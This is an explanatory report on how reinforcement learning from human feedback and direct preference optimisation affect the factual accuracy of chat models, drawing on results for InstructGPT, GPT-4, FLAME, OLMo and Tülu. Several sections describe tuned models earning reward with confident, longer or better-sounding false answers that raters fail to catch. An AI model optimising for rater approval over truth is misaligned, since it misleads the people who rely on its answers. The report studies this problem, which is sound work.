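# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: its effect on the factual accuracy of chat models, and its costs for organisations that build on other firms' models

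## How chat models are tuned on human rankings, and what counts as a factual error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces the technique to work on simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers later used it to improve summaries, and in 2022 OpenAI applied it to general instructions with InstructGPT and to conversation with ChatGPT. Most chat assistants since then have been trained with some version of it.

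Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the answers people prefer, which are often but not necessarily accurate. Many organisations build chat models on another firm's base model, so they inherit the effects of that firm's tuning and have to pay to change them. Whether tuning makes a model more accurate depends partly on whether accuracy means more right answers or fewer wrong ones, because one model can do better than another on the first measure and worse on the second.

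### Three stages of training

Training first produces a base model, which learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. It picks up many facts this way, but only as a by-product. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text carries no true-or-false labels. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in real text.

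*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind OpenAI's article, proves that a well-fitted base model will make some errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. The later stages of training therefore start with a model that already makes errors. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the base model to hallucinate (present a falsehood as fact) on at least 20% of birthdays.

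The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to example prompts, and the model learns to imitate those answers. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote them. The model is still trained to predict text, much as in the first stage, but the text is now the kind an assistant should produce.

Preference tuning, the last stage, uses judgements of which answer is better. RLHF is its best-known form. Ouyang and colleagues showed each rater between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write a good one themselves.

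### From rankings to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise, and a ranking has no numbers in it. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry rule, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score r and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises an answer's chance to 73%, 2 points to 88%, and 3 points to 95%. A probability suits the data better than a fixed verdict because raters disagree. Those who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another a little under three-quarters of the time.

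The scores come from a reward model. Developers usually take a copy of the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the raters' preferences as probable as possible. For each pair of answers, the penalty is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the answer the rater chose and r_l is the score of the other answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training reduces the penalty by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

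The reward model's predicted preferences depend only on the differences between answers' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would change none of them, so there is no score above which an answer counts as acceptable or true. When a rater compares two false answers and picks the better-written one, the reward model learns to score that one higher, just as it would if that answer were correct.

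### The objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model being tuned gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability in the model it started from, normally the SFT model. The objective, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, is:

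maximise the average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's own answers, and it equals zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers resembling those the raters saw. Without it, the language model could end up producing strange text that happens to score well, or giving one high-scoring answer every time. InstructGPT's objective also included a term for ordinary text prediction, which reversed some of the decline that RLHF had caused on standard language tests.

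This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Real training runs, which mostly use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, only approximate this target.

Suppose a question has just two possible answers, and the starting model gives the true one 75% of the time and the false one 25%. The false answer sounds better to raters and scores 1 point higher. With β at 0.5, its probability is multiplied by exp(1/0.5), about 7.4, and after rescaling the tuned model gives the false answer 71% of the time. With β at 2, it would give the false answer only 35% of the time. If raters instead favoured the true answer by 1 point, with β at 0.5, the true answer would rise from 75% to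 96%. An answer with zero probability in the starting model keeps zero probability at the optimum, so on this picture tuning changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

### Doing without the reward model

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it takes a lot of work. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution to the reinforcement learning problem makes the reward model unnecessary, and they called the resulting method direct preference optimisation (DPO).

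Start by turning the solution around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the rescaling constant for prompt x. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute.

Then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry rule. The rule uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and since log Z(x) is identical in both, it cancels:

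P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · log[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β · log[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)] )

Everything on the right is now a probability that the language model supplies. The developer can therefore train the model directly to make the raters' choices probable, much as they would have trained a reward model, without any reinforcement learning. The derivation is now textbook material, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) goes through the same steps. DPO is simpler than RLHF, but it aims at the same optimum and learns from the same sort of comparisons, so switching to it does not by itself bring facts into the training.

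### Where truth comes in

The symbols above stand for a prompt, an answer, a score that tracks raters' choices, a starting model and a penalty for moving away from it. None of them represents whether the answer is true. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said the model gave plausible but wrong answers partly because, during reinforcement learning, "there's currently no source of truth" (OpenAI, 2022).

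Tuning on human rankings rewards true answers only to the extent that raters can recognise and prefer them. Developers can ask raters to do so. OpenAI's written guidance for judging InstructGPT's outputs defined a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead, and it gave examples, such as a summary that includes only details from the original text. But Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when labelling the training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Any gain in truthfulness that InstructGPT showed therefore came from rankings that had not made truthfulness the top priority.

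A reward can also measure factual accuracy directly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an answer to a short factual question a reward of 1 if it is correct or openly expresses uncertainty, and 0 if it is wrong. This makes truth part of the training objective, but it requires something to check the answers against.

### Kinds of factual error

A model can make errors about a text it has been given or about the world. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls these closed-domain and open-domain hallucinations. If a model summarises an article and includes a figure that the article does not, that is a closed-domain error, even if the figure is correct. If it is asked who won an election, with no text supplied, and confidently gives a wrong name, that is an open-domain error. A rater needs only the supplied text to find a closed-domain error, but spotting an open-domain error takes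 outside knowledge that the rater may not have.

Some open-domain errors need separate treatment because they come from the training text itself. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contrasts two false answers from GPT-3, the base model for InstructGPT. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis, a claim it had learned because people write it so often. The paper calls this an "imitative falsehood", a false statement that the training text makes likely. Better prediction of text should make such errors more common.

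TruthfulQA tests models for imitative falsehoods. Its 817 questions span 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, and each is one that some people would answer wrongly because of a mistaken belief. A claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so a statement that holds only within astrology is false. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score. Lin and colleagues therefore score informativeness separately, and the most useful figure is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

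The TruthfulQA team tested their draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it reliably answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 that they expected to be hard, without testing them. GPT-3 therefore does somewhat worse on TruthfulQA than it would on similar questions that weren't selected this way, which gives newer models a slight advantage when they are compared with it. A multiple-choice version compares the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made true and false answers, and its scores are not interchangeable with those for written answers.

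*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) follows a survey that separates factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge of the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied text or instructions. This is close to the split between open and closed domains. Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations that contradict the prompt "intrinsic". Their example is a request to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which one model answered with "two" or "three" in all ten trials.

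*HalluLens* (2025) departs further from ordinary usage. It defines an "extrinsic" hallucination as text inconsistent with the training data, so an answer that is out of date because the world changed does not count. By the same reasoning, a misconception repeated often in the training data does not count either. The distinction is useful for finding the causes of errors, but both answers are still wrong for a person who relies on them. The broader sense of hallucination (a statement presented as fact that is false, or that the supplied text does not support) covers both.

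### Right, wrong and unanswered

A model that cannot answer a question may guess or abstain, which means declining or replying "I don't know". When a model can abstain, the number of wrong answers can't be worked out from the number of right ones alone.

Two hypothetical models are each asked the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on the other 30.

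| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right, of all questions) | 60% | 55% |
| Error rate (wrong, of all questions) | 40% | 15% |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 30% |
| Right, of questions attempted | 60% | 79% |
| F-score | 60% | 65% |
| Points, if a wrong answer costs 1 | 20 | 40 |

A has the higher accuracy. But if the two models have the same knowledge, B's 30 abstentions lost it 5 right answers and avoided 25 wrong ones, which most people looking up a drug dose would prefer. OpenAI reported a similar pattern on one short-answer test, where its older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on about half.

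Scoring models on accuracy alone rewards guessing, because a guess sometimes earns a point and an abstention never does. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that hallucinations persist partly because this kind of scoring dominates. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) still ranks models by accuracy, but it also reports how often each model declines to answer and how accurate it is when it does answer. That last figure rewards abstaining, since a model can raise it by attempting only the easiest questions.

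*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) proposes the F-score in the table as a single summary number. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. A model can still raise its F-score by guessing. Model B, for example, would do so by attempting any further question that it had more than about a 32% chance of answering correctly.

The same paper describes a cleaner scoring rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts p points for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds p/(1 + p), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. To follow the rule well, a model must be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. In the made-up case, B scores higher than A when the penalty exceeds a fifth of a point, so A is the better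 choice only for someone who thinks errors matter very little.

All of these figures depend on answers being marked correctly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that when a grader accepts only exact matches with a listed answer, some answers marked wrong are valid but missing from the list.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography or a report is rarely just right or wrong. In an early version of ChatGPT, 40% of sentences mixed claims that a reference source supported with claims that it did not. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, dealt with this by going below the sentence. They split an answer into atomic facts, meaning short statements with one piece of information each, and check each one against a chosen source:

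score of one answer = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

A model's FActScore is the average score of its answers, excluding prompts it doesn't respond to. In the paper's opening illustration, one answer scores 66.7% and another 10%. Both would score zero under a rule that fails any answer containing an error.

The measure rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia because these assumptions hold fairly well there. They hold poorly for contested history or for medical advice, where one wrong claim can outweigh twenty right ones. An unsupported claim is also not necessarily false. Some claims failed the check because the relevant Wikipedia page did not mention them, such as a statement that an actor had given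 money to charity.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated the work. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps their two steps of extracting the atomic facts with a model and then validating them against the source. The best automatic variants came within 2 percentage points of the human scores on average, but which variant was best depended on the model under test. They also misjudged individual claims more often than the close averages suggest.

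FActScore measures precision only. It leaves out prompts on which the model abstains and doesn't measure what an answer omits. One biography of Mary I of England in the paper scores well even though it doesn't explain how she became queen. The score also doesn't show how many unsupported claims an answer contains. An answer with 40 claims and a score of 75% contains 10, while one with 20 claims and a lower score of 70% contains only 6. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims beside the score. These figures are especially useful for models tuned on human preferences, because OpenAI says the people who ranked answers for ChatGPT tended to prefer longer ones.

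## Whether models become more accurate after preference tuning

The measured effect of preference tuning on accuracy often depends on whether the tuned model is compared with its base model or with the SFT model. Preference-tuned models tend to do clearly better than their base models on questions that invite popular misconceptions, but GPT-4 scored almost the same on exams before and after the tuning. Results against SFT models are more mixed, because preference tuning has often added false statements along with true ones.

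### InstructGPT

The best-known early figures concern InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues took closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text, from prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted, and had raters mark whether each output contained hallucinations. GPT-3, the base model, made up information in 41% of outputs, compared with 21% for InstructGPT.

That comparison skips the SFT stage. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the company's announcement of the models, fills the gap:

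| Measure | GPT-3 (base) | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain outputs with made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

In the first row, the hallucination rate after RLHF is more than double the rate after SFT, but less than half that of GPT-3. The popular reading that RLHF made hallucination worse is therefore right only in comparison with SFT, and the row covers only closed-domain errors. On TruthfulQA, where the errors come from the model's own memory, InstructGPT scored about twice as high as either GPT-3 or the SFT model, and SFT brought no gain over GPT-3.

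The SFT model's 7.8% hallucination rate may make it look more accurate than it is. Raters marked each output as a whole, so a long summary with one invented detail counts the same as one that is entirely invented, and longer outputs have more room for mistakes. In their toxicity tests, Ouyang and colleagues suspected the SFT model of giving "very short or degenerate responses". If it also wrote shorter summaries, part of its advantage came from writing less. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs overall.

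GPT-3's 41% has a different problem, because a base model often doesn't attempt the task. In OpenAI's example, a user asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old, and it responds with similar requests, such as one to explain the theory of gravity. Some of the improvement over GPT-3 therefore probably comes from learning to follow the prompt, which SFT alone can teach.

The two published error rates for InstructGPT, 21% in the paper and 17.2% in OpenAI's announcement, ought to match. Neither document explains the difference. They may report results for different variants, because Ouyang and colleagues trained one RLHF variant with an added term for ordinary text prediction and another without it. OpenAI also mentions that its deployed models were updated versions trained slightly differently, but that seems a less likely cause because the announcement's toxicity scores are identical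 to the paper's scores for its largest models. With either figure, InstructGPT's error rate is about half of GPT-3's or less, but more than twice the SFT model's.

The paper's appendix shows more of what happened on TruthfulQA. These are automatically graded results for the largest models, with GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and InstructGPT in its usual form, which includes the text-prediction term:

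| Prompt and measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sample answers: truthful | 28% | 52% | 71% |
| Six sample answers: truthful and informative | 25% | 27% | 69% |
| Samples plus an instruction to abstain if unsure: truthful | 44% | 85% | 61% |
| Samples plus an instruction to abstain if unsure: truthful and informative | 24% | 21% | 32% |

SFT, which trains only on sample answers, nearly doubled the share of truthful answers, but almost all the extra ones were uninformative. RLHF reduced false answers further and made nearly all the truthful ones informative. Its 42-point lead over SFT on the combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness therefore came about equally from answering the question and from avoiding error.

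The second prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. With this prompt, InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 on the combined measure shrank from 44 points to 7, and the SFT model gave far fewer false answers than InstructGPT. For the RLHF variant without the text-prediction term, 94% of answers were truthful and 59% were both truthful and informative. A single TruthfulQA score for "the RLHF model" therefore leaves out large differences between prompts and between RLHF variants. The announcement's three scores don't match the results for any single prompt in the appendix, possibly because they come from the human grading that the paper uses for its main result.

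Filtering TruthfulQA's questions against GPT-3 explains little of InstructGPT's lead, which was only a couple of percentage points smaller on the unfiltered questions. Model size mattered more, since in the human grading the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Fine-tuning lowered reading comprehension scores on SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about a supplied passage and measures how much the model's words overlap with a reference answer. Without sample questions in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 64, the SFT model 58, and the RLHF models 60 with the text-prediction term and 44 without it. Wordier answers lose points even when they are correct, so errors do not account for the whole drop. Even so, these scores provide no evidence that RLHF makes a model more careful with a supplied text.

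Ouyang and colleagues also give examples of InstructGPT's remaining faults. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed them to "some experts". When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The second answer is evasive but would probably not be marked false on a truthfulness test. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they caused such answers by telling raters to reward humility about what one knows.

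### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a cleaner test of RLHF's effect on a model's knowledge. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. The prompts included worked examples, so failure to recognise the task did not lower the base model's score, as it probably did with GPT-3.

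On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, by contrast, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, while the tuned model did far better. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, GPT-4 chose "yes" rather than the proverb's claim that you can't. But when asked for the surname of a guitarist and singer called Elvis, the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins.

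The two results are compatible because exam questions mostly test whether the model has learned a fact, and RLHF supplies few new facts. TruthfulQA questions often test whether the model is more likely to give an accurate statement or a common misconception when both are familiar from its training. Training on rankings can shift those probabilities without teaching the model anything new, much as the formula for the optimum of RLHF predicts.

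The exam result is stronger evidence than the TruthfulQA result. TruthfulQA had been public since 2021, and OpenAI did not check whether its questions were in the RLHF data. If they were, some of the gain could come from memorisation. OpenAI did check for exam questions that were in the training data, and it reported the lower of the scores with and without them.

The GPT-4 report also says that the later stages of training improved factuality. GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factual tests, but the two have different base models, so the lead can't be attributed to tuning. The report isolates the effect of RLHF on GPT-4's accuracy only for TruthfulQA, and the same training made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it was right.

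### FLAME: more true claims and more false ones

Exams and TruthfulQA call for short answers, but people often ask chat models for long ones. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024; not the TruthfulQA team) examined a model's long answers after each of the two stages of tuning. They started from Llama-2 70B, an open-weight base model from Meta. For SFT they used 3,200 instructions with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations.

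In the preference stage, the SFT model wrote several answers to each of about 20,000 further instructions and graded them itself, and DPO then trained it on the resulting pairs. Because no humans rated the answers, FLAME is evidence about preference tuning in general and only indirectly about RLHF.

The team asked each version for biographies of 183 people and had an automatic checker compute the FActScore:

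| Model | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five examples | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After SFT | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After SFT and DPO | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chat version | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |
| FLAME's modified SFT and DPO | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

SFT lowered accuracy by 8.4 points and DPO lowered it by 2.4. Both stages added correct and wrong claims, but only about three in ten were correct, a much lower share than the base model's average. A researcher who intends to check every claim might still prefer the DPO model, which supplies nine more correct claims per biography than the base model, but the base model is the better choice for anyone who plans to copy the text unchecked.

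The base model was also given five sample biographies, which showed it what to write and roughly how much. It wrote about half as many claims as the DPO model, and some of its higher score may come from stopping before it ran out of facts it had learned. The paper's example of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known name, fits this explanation. The DPO model wrote a detailed biography of her with many errors, while the SFT model wrote a shorter one.

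Llama-2-Chat did worst. Meta tuned it with RLHF on proprietary data, so it is the only model in the table that learned from human rankings. But the table has no score for it between SFT and RLHF, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 20-point drop from the base model came from each stage.

Biographies were the least favourable of FLAME's three test sets for DPO. On 241 factual requests from a general instruction-following test, DPO raised the FActScore from 38.6 to 41.6. On FAVA, a set of 141 knowledge-heavy requests, the score fell from 54.4 to 52.9, but correct claims per answer rose from 21.2 to 28.1, while wrong ones rose only from 25.8 to 26.8. When the claims from all FAVA answers are pooled, the share that were correct rose from 45% to 51%.

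The score and the pooled share can move in opposite directions because FActScore averages the percentages of individual answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Whether DPO made the model less accurate on FAVA therefore depends on whether one gives equal weight to each answer or to each claim.

Longer answers were not always less accurate. DPO lengthened the biographies by 22% and the answers on the other two sets by well over half, yet accuracy fell most on the biographies. This is likely because the model had more information left to add about general topics than about obscure people. The DPO model made more wrong claims per answer than the SFT model on all three sets, but the proportion of wrong claims clearly rose only on biographies.

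Lin and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA, but scored the answers by their word overlap with reference answers, using two standard measures. DPO lowered one score and raised the other. The team attributes this to the difference in answer length, so we can't tell from these scores whether DPO made the model more or less truthful.

### When more factual training text makes a model less factual

FLAME's pilot study, on the smaller Llama-2 7B, suggests why SFT on good human answers would make a model less accurate. The base model had a FActScore of 39.1 on biographies by itself, and 55.4 when a search component fetched relevant text for it. The team then had both setups write biographies of 500 other people, and used these as training data for models that would work without search.

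Although the search-assisted biographies were better, SFT on them produced a model that scored 35.7, compared with 37.9 for SFT on the base model's own unaided biographies. Preference tuning widened the gap. When DPO treated search-assisted biographies as the better answers and unaided ones as the worse, the score fell to 23.5, with 34.9 wrong claims and 12.7 correct ones per biography. When both answers in each pair came from the unaided model and the better one was chosen by FActScore, the score rose to 41.6.

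Lin and colleagues infer that the search-assisted text contained facts that the model didn't know. A model is unlikely to learn an unfamiliar person's birthplace reliably from one example, but it can easily learn that a good biography gives a birthplace. It then gives a birthplace whether or not it knows the right one. The SFT result would be weak evidence by itself, since it is a difference of 2.2 points in one small model, but the 12-point drop after DPO is much stronger evidence.

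The remedy that gives FLAME its name, factuality-aware alignment, applies this lesson to both stages:

1. The SFT model sorts the instructions into those that call for facts and those that don't. A request for a history of coffee goes into the first group, and a story about a pig who goes to the moon goes into the second.
2. For factual instructions, SFT uses answers written by the base model itself, which saw a few human answers as examples. For the rest, it uses the human answers.
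3. DPO uses the ordinary preference pairs plus a second set for factual instructions. An automatic checker that works much like FActScore prefers the answer with the larger share of correct claims. The team discards any of these pairs whose two answers differ greatly in helpfulness.

The resulting model scored 47.9 on biographies, against 42.3 for ordinary tuning, and gained about 7 points on the general requests and 6 on FAVA. An automated judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinary model 51% of the time, so the gain in accuracy did not make its answers less helpful. The change to SFT contributed more on biographies, raising the score to 46.3 on its own, while the change to DPO alone raised it to 44.9.

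The training had to account for helpfulness as well as accuracy. When the team applied DPO to the ordinary SFT model with factual pairs alone, the score was 47.1, but the judge preferred the resulting model to the ordinary DPO model only 41% of the time. Sorting the instructions also helped, because without it both stages produced models that did less well on general requests.

Even with the full method, the model scored 5 points below the base model on biographies, although it produced 25.9 correct claims per biography, compared with the base model's 15.3.

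FLAME's SFT step did worse than ordinary SFT in a later test. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied it to Qwen 3 4B, a much smaller base model than FLAME's Llama-2 70B, with answers from the same Open Assistant collection. On biographies, the source supported 34% of the resulting model's claims, compared with 36% after ordinary SFT. On a broader test the figures were 73% and 77%. Becker and colleagues point out that a base model's own answers contain errors, which training may reinforce. That would hurt a small model more than a large one. Their other experiments support the idea behind FLAME, that SFT should not train a model to state facts it lacks. They did not test FLAME's DPO step.

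### Open models that publish every stage

Most companies release only the finished chat model, so outsiders can't compare it with the version before preference tuning. The Allen Institute for AI, however, publishes a copy of its OLMo and Tülu models from each stage of training. The latest versions also go through a third tuning stage after SFT and DPO, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this stage a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example in mathematics, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preference.

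Becker and colleagues tested the stages of OLMo 3 7B on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, which asks about 500 real people, places and other things, around half of them without a Wikipedia page. The unsupported counts below follow from the paper's other figures:

| Test and stage | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, SFT | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 | 30.7% |
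| Biographies, DPO | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 | 45.7% |
| Biographies, RLVR | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 | 51.8% |
| WildHalu, SFT | 7 | 6,939 | about 2,000 | 77.9% |
| WildHalu, DPO | 25 | 7,566 | about 2,300 | 76.6% |
| WildHalu, RLVR | 29 | 7,235 | about 2,000 | 78.5% |

On biographies, DPO cut the number of unsupported claims by about 40% and slightly raised the number of supported ones, the opposite of FLAME's result. The main change was that the DPO model declined to write 200 of the 500 biographies, while the SFT model declined 9. In the biographies it did write, the DPO model made almost twice as many supported claims as the SFT model and nearly as many unsupported ones, about 21 per biography. That improvement may be partly because the people it still wrote about were probably better known.

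The change looks even larger in the FActScore that Becker and colleagues report, which rose from 34.7 to 66.3 after DPO. Their version of the score counts every refusal as a fully supported answer. That suits an organisation whose priority is avoiding errors, but a user who wanted a biography and didn't get one would disagree. The share of supported claims leaves out refusals, so it is a better measure of the accuracy of the text users read.

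OLMo 3's results on WildHalu are more like those in FLAME. The model rarely refused to answer, and after DPO it made about 630 more supported claims and 340 more unsupported ones. The share of claims that were supported fell by about one percentage point, then recovered after RLVR. OLMo 3's preference stage therefore made the model much more accurate only on the test where it also made the model far more willing to abstain.

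It is hard to tell which part of the training taught OLMo 3 to refuse. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the SFT stage of this chat version started from a model that had already been through SFT for step-by-step reasoning, rather than from the base model. The DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs, some of which a GPT model had judged. Becker and colleagues give no score for the base model, so their figures show what DPO did after SFT but not whether SFT had already done harm.

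In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 short-answer factual questions to the base model Llama 3.1 8B and to each training stage of Tülu 3 8B, which is built on it. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave the pieces of text in it an average probability of at least 95%. The base model gave confident right answers to 6.5% of questions and confident wrong ones to 0.3%. These figures rose to 13.3% and 1.2% after SFT, 21.3% and 2.8% after DPO, and 24.6% and 3.8% after RLVR.

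The numbers of right and wrong confident answers both rose here too, and length can't explain the increase, because answers averaged only about three word-pieces at every stage. Wrong answers rose faster, so the share of confident answers that were right fell from 96% in the base model to 88% after DPO. Someone who trusted only a model's most confident answers would therefore get many more answers from the tuned model, but a higher proportion of them would be wrong. These figures cover only the answers that passed the confidence threshold, so they don't show whether Tülu 3 became more or less accurate overall.

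Preference tuning again raised scores on TruthfulQA in *Fixing It in Post* (2025). Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.2 as a base model, 46.4 after SFT on the Tülu data, and 56.3 after DPO. OpenAI's InstructGPT figures follow the same pattern, with little effect from SFT and a large one from preference tuning. But the pattern depends on the SFT data. In the same experiment, SFT alone on a different collection, SmolTalk, brought the model to 55.7, nearly as high as the Tülu data and DPO together, and DPO then raised it to 62.5.

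*Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) found that DPO sharply reduced the scores of an earlier generation of models, Tülu 2, on TyDi QA, a question-answering test in many languages. An average over English-language tests would not have shown this drop. Most of the models' capabilities stayed about the same, and their answers became longer. The paper suggests that adding multilingual data to both stages of tuning might fix the drop in TyDi QA scores.

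### Human and machine preferences

Much of this evidence comes from models trained on preferences generated by AI rather than by people. FLAME's model graded its own answers, and OLMo 3 was trained partly on a GPT model's judgements. InstructGPT, GPT-4 and Llama-2-Chat were trained on human rankings, but they date from 2022 and 2023, and only InstructGPT has published accuracy figures for the stage between the base model and RLHF. The clearest stage-by-stage results for recent models therefore come from DPO training on preferences that were at least partly machine-generated.

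Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) isolated the effect of human preferences in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They applied RLHF with general-purpose human preference data and tested the models on truthfulness, toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics and privacy. They found that RLHF did not automatically improve results on these measures and often worsened them. InstructGPT's raters had passed a screening test and worked from a written definition of truthfulness. People who supply general-purpose preferences may have had no such guidance and may have chosen the answer they liked better.

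## Why people's rankings can favour a false answer

The argument that RLHF should make a model more accurate depends on four premises:

1. Raters can tell true answers from false ones.
2. They prefer the true ones.
3. The reward model learns that preference, and not a preference for something that often accompanies true answers, such as length or detail.
4. The tuned model raises its score by being right.

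The argument fails if any of the four premises is false. For example, if raters believe confident errors, a reward model that copies their judgements perfectly will give those errors high scores. Each premise seems to hold some of the time, which helps to explain why preference tuning has improved accuracy on some tests and not on others.

### Whether raters notice errors

Crowdworkers miss most factual errors, and they miss more of them when the wording is assertive. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five chat models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. Extra instructions, which the raters could not see, made some outputs assertive and others cautious. Crowdworkers marked whether each output contained a factual error, and the three researchers carefully checked a smaller sample to estimate the true rate. Leaving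 out refusals, the shares of outputs with a factual error were:

| Wording | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers found errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate in outputs with ordinary wording, less than a tenth in assertive ones, and more than half in cautious ones. The two groups ranked the styles in opposite orders by error rate. The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious outputs, partly because these were shorter and made fewer claims, while crowdworkers found the most errors there.

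The researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so the difference between their 20.3% and 24.6% is only a couple of errors. They also knew what they were testing. But the gap between their results and the crowdworkers' is much too large to be due to chance.

Raters also have trouble judging facts separately from an answer's other qualities. Hosking and colleagues showed them some answers that belonged to a different prompt, which made the answers irrelevant but no less factually accurate. Raters still marked them down for factual accuracy, which suggests that a bad overall impression lowers the marks for everything.

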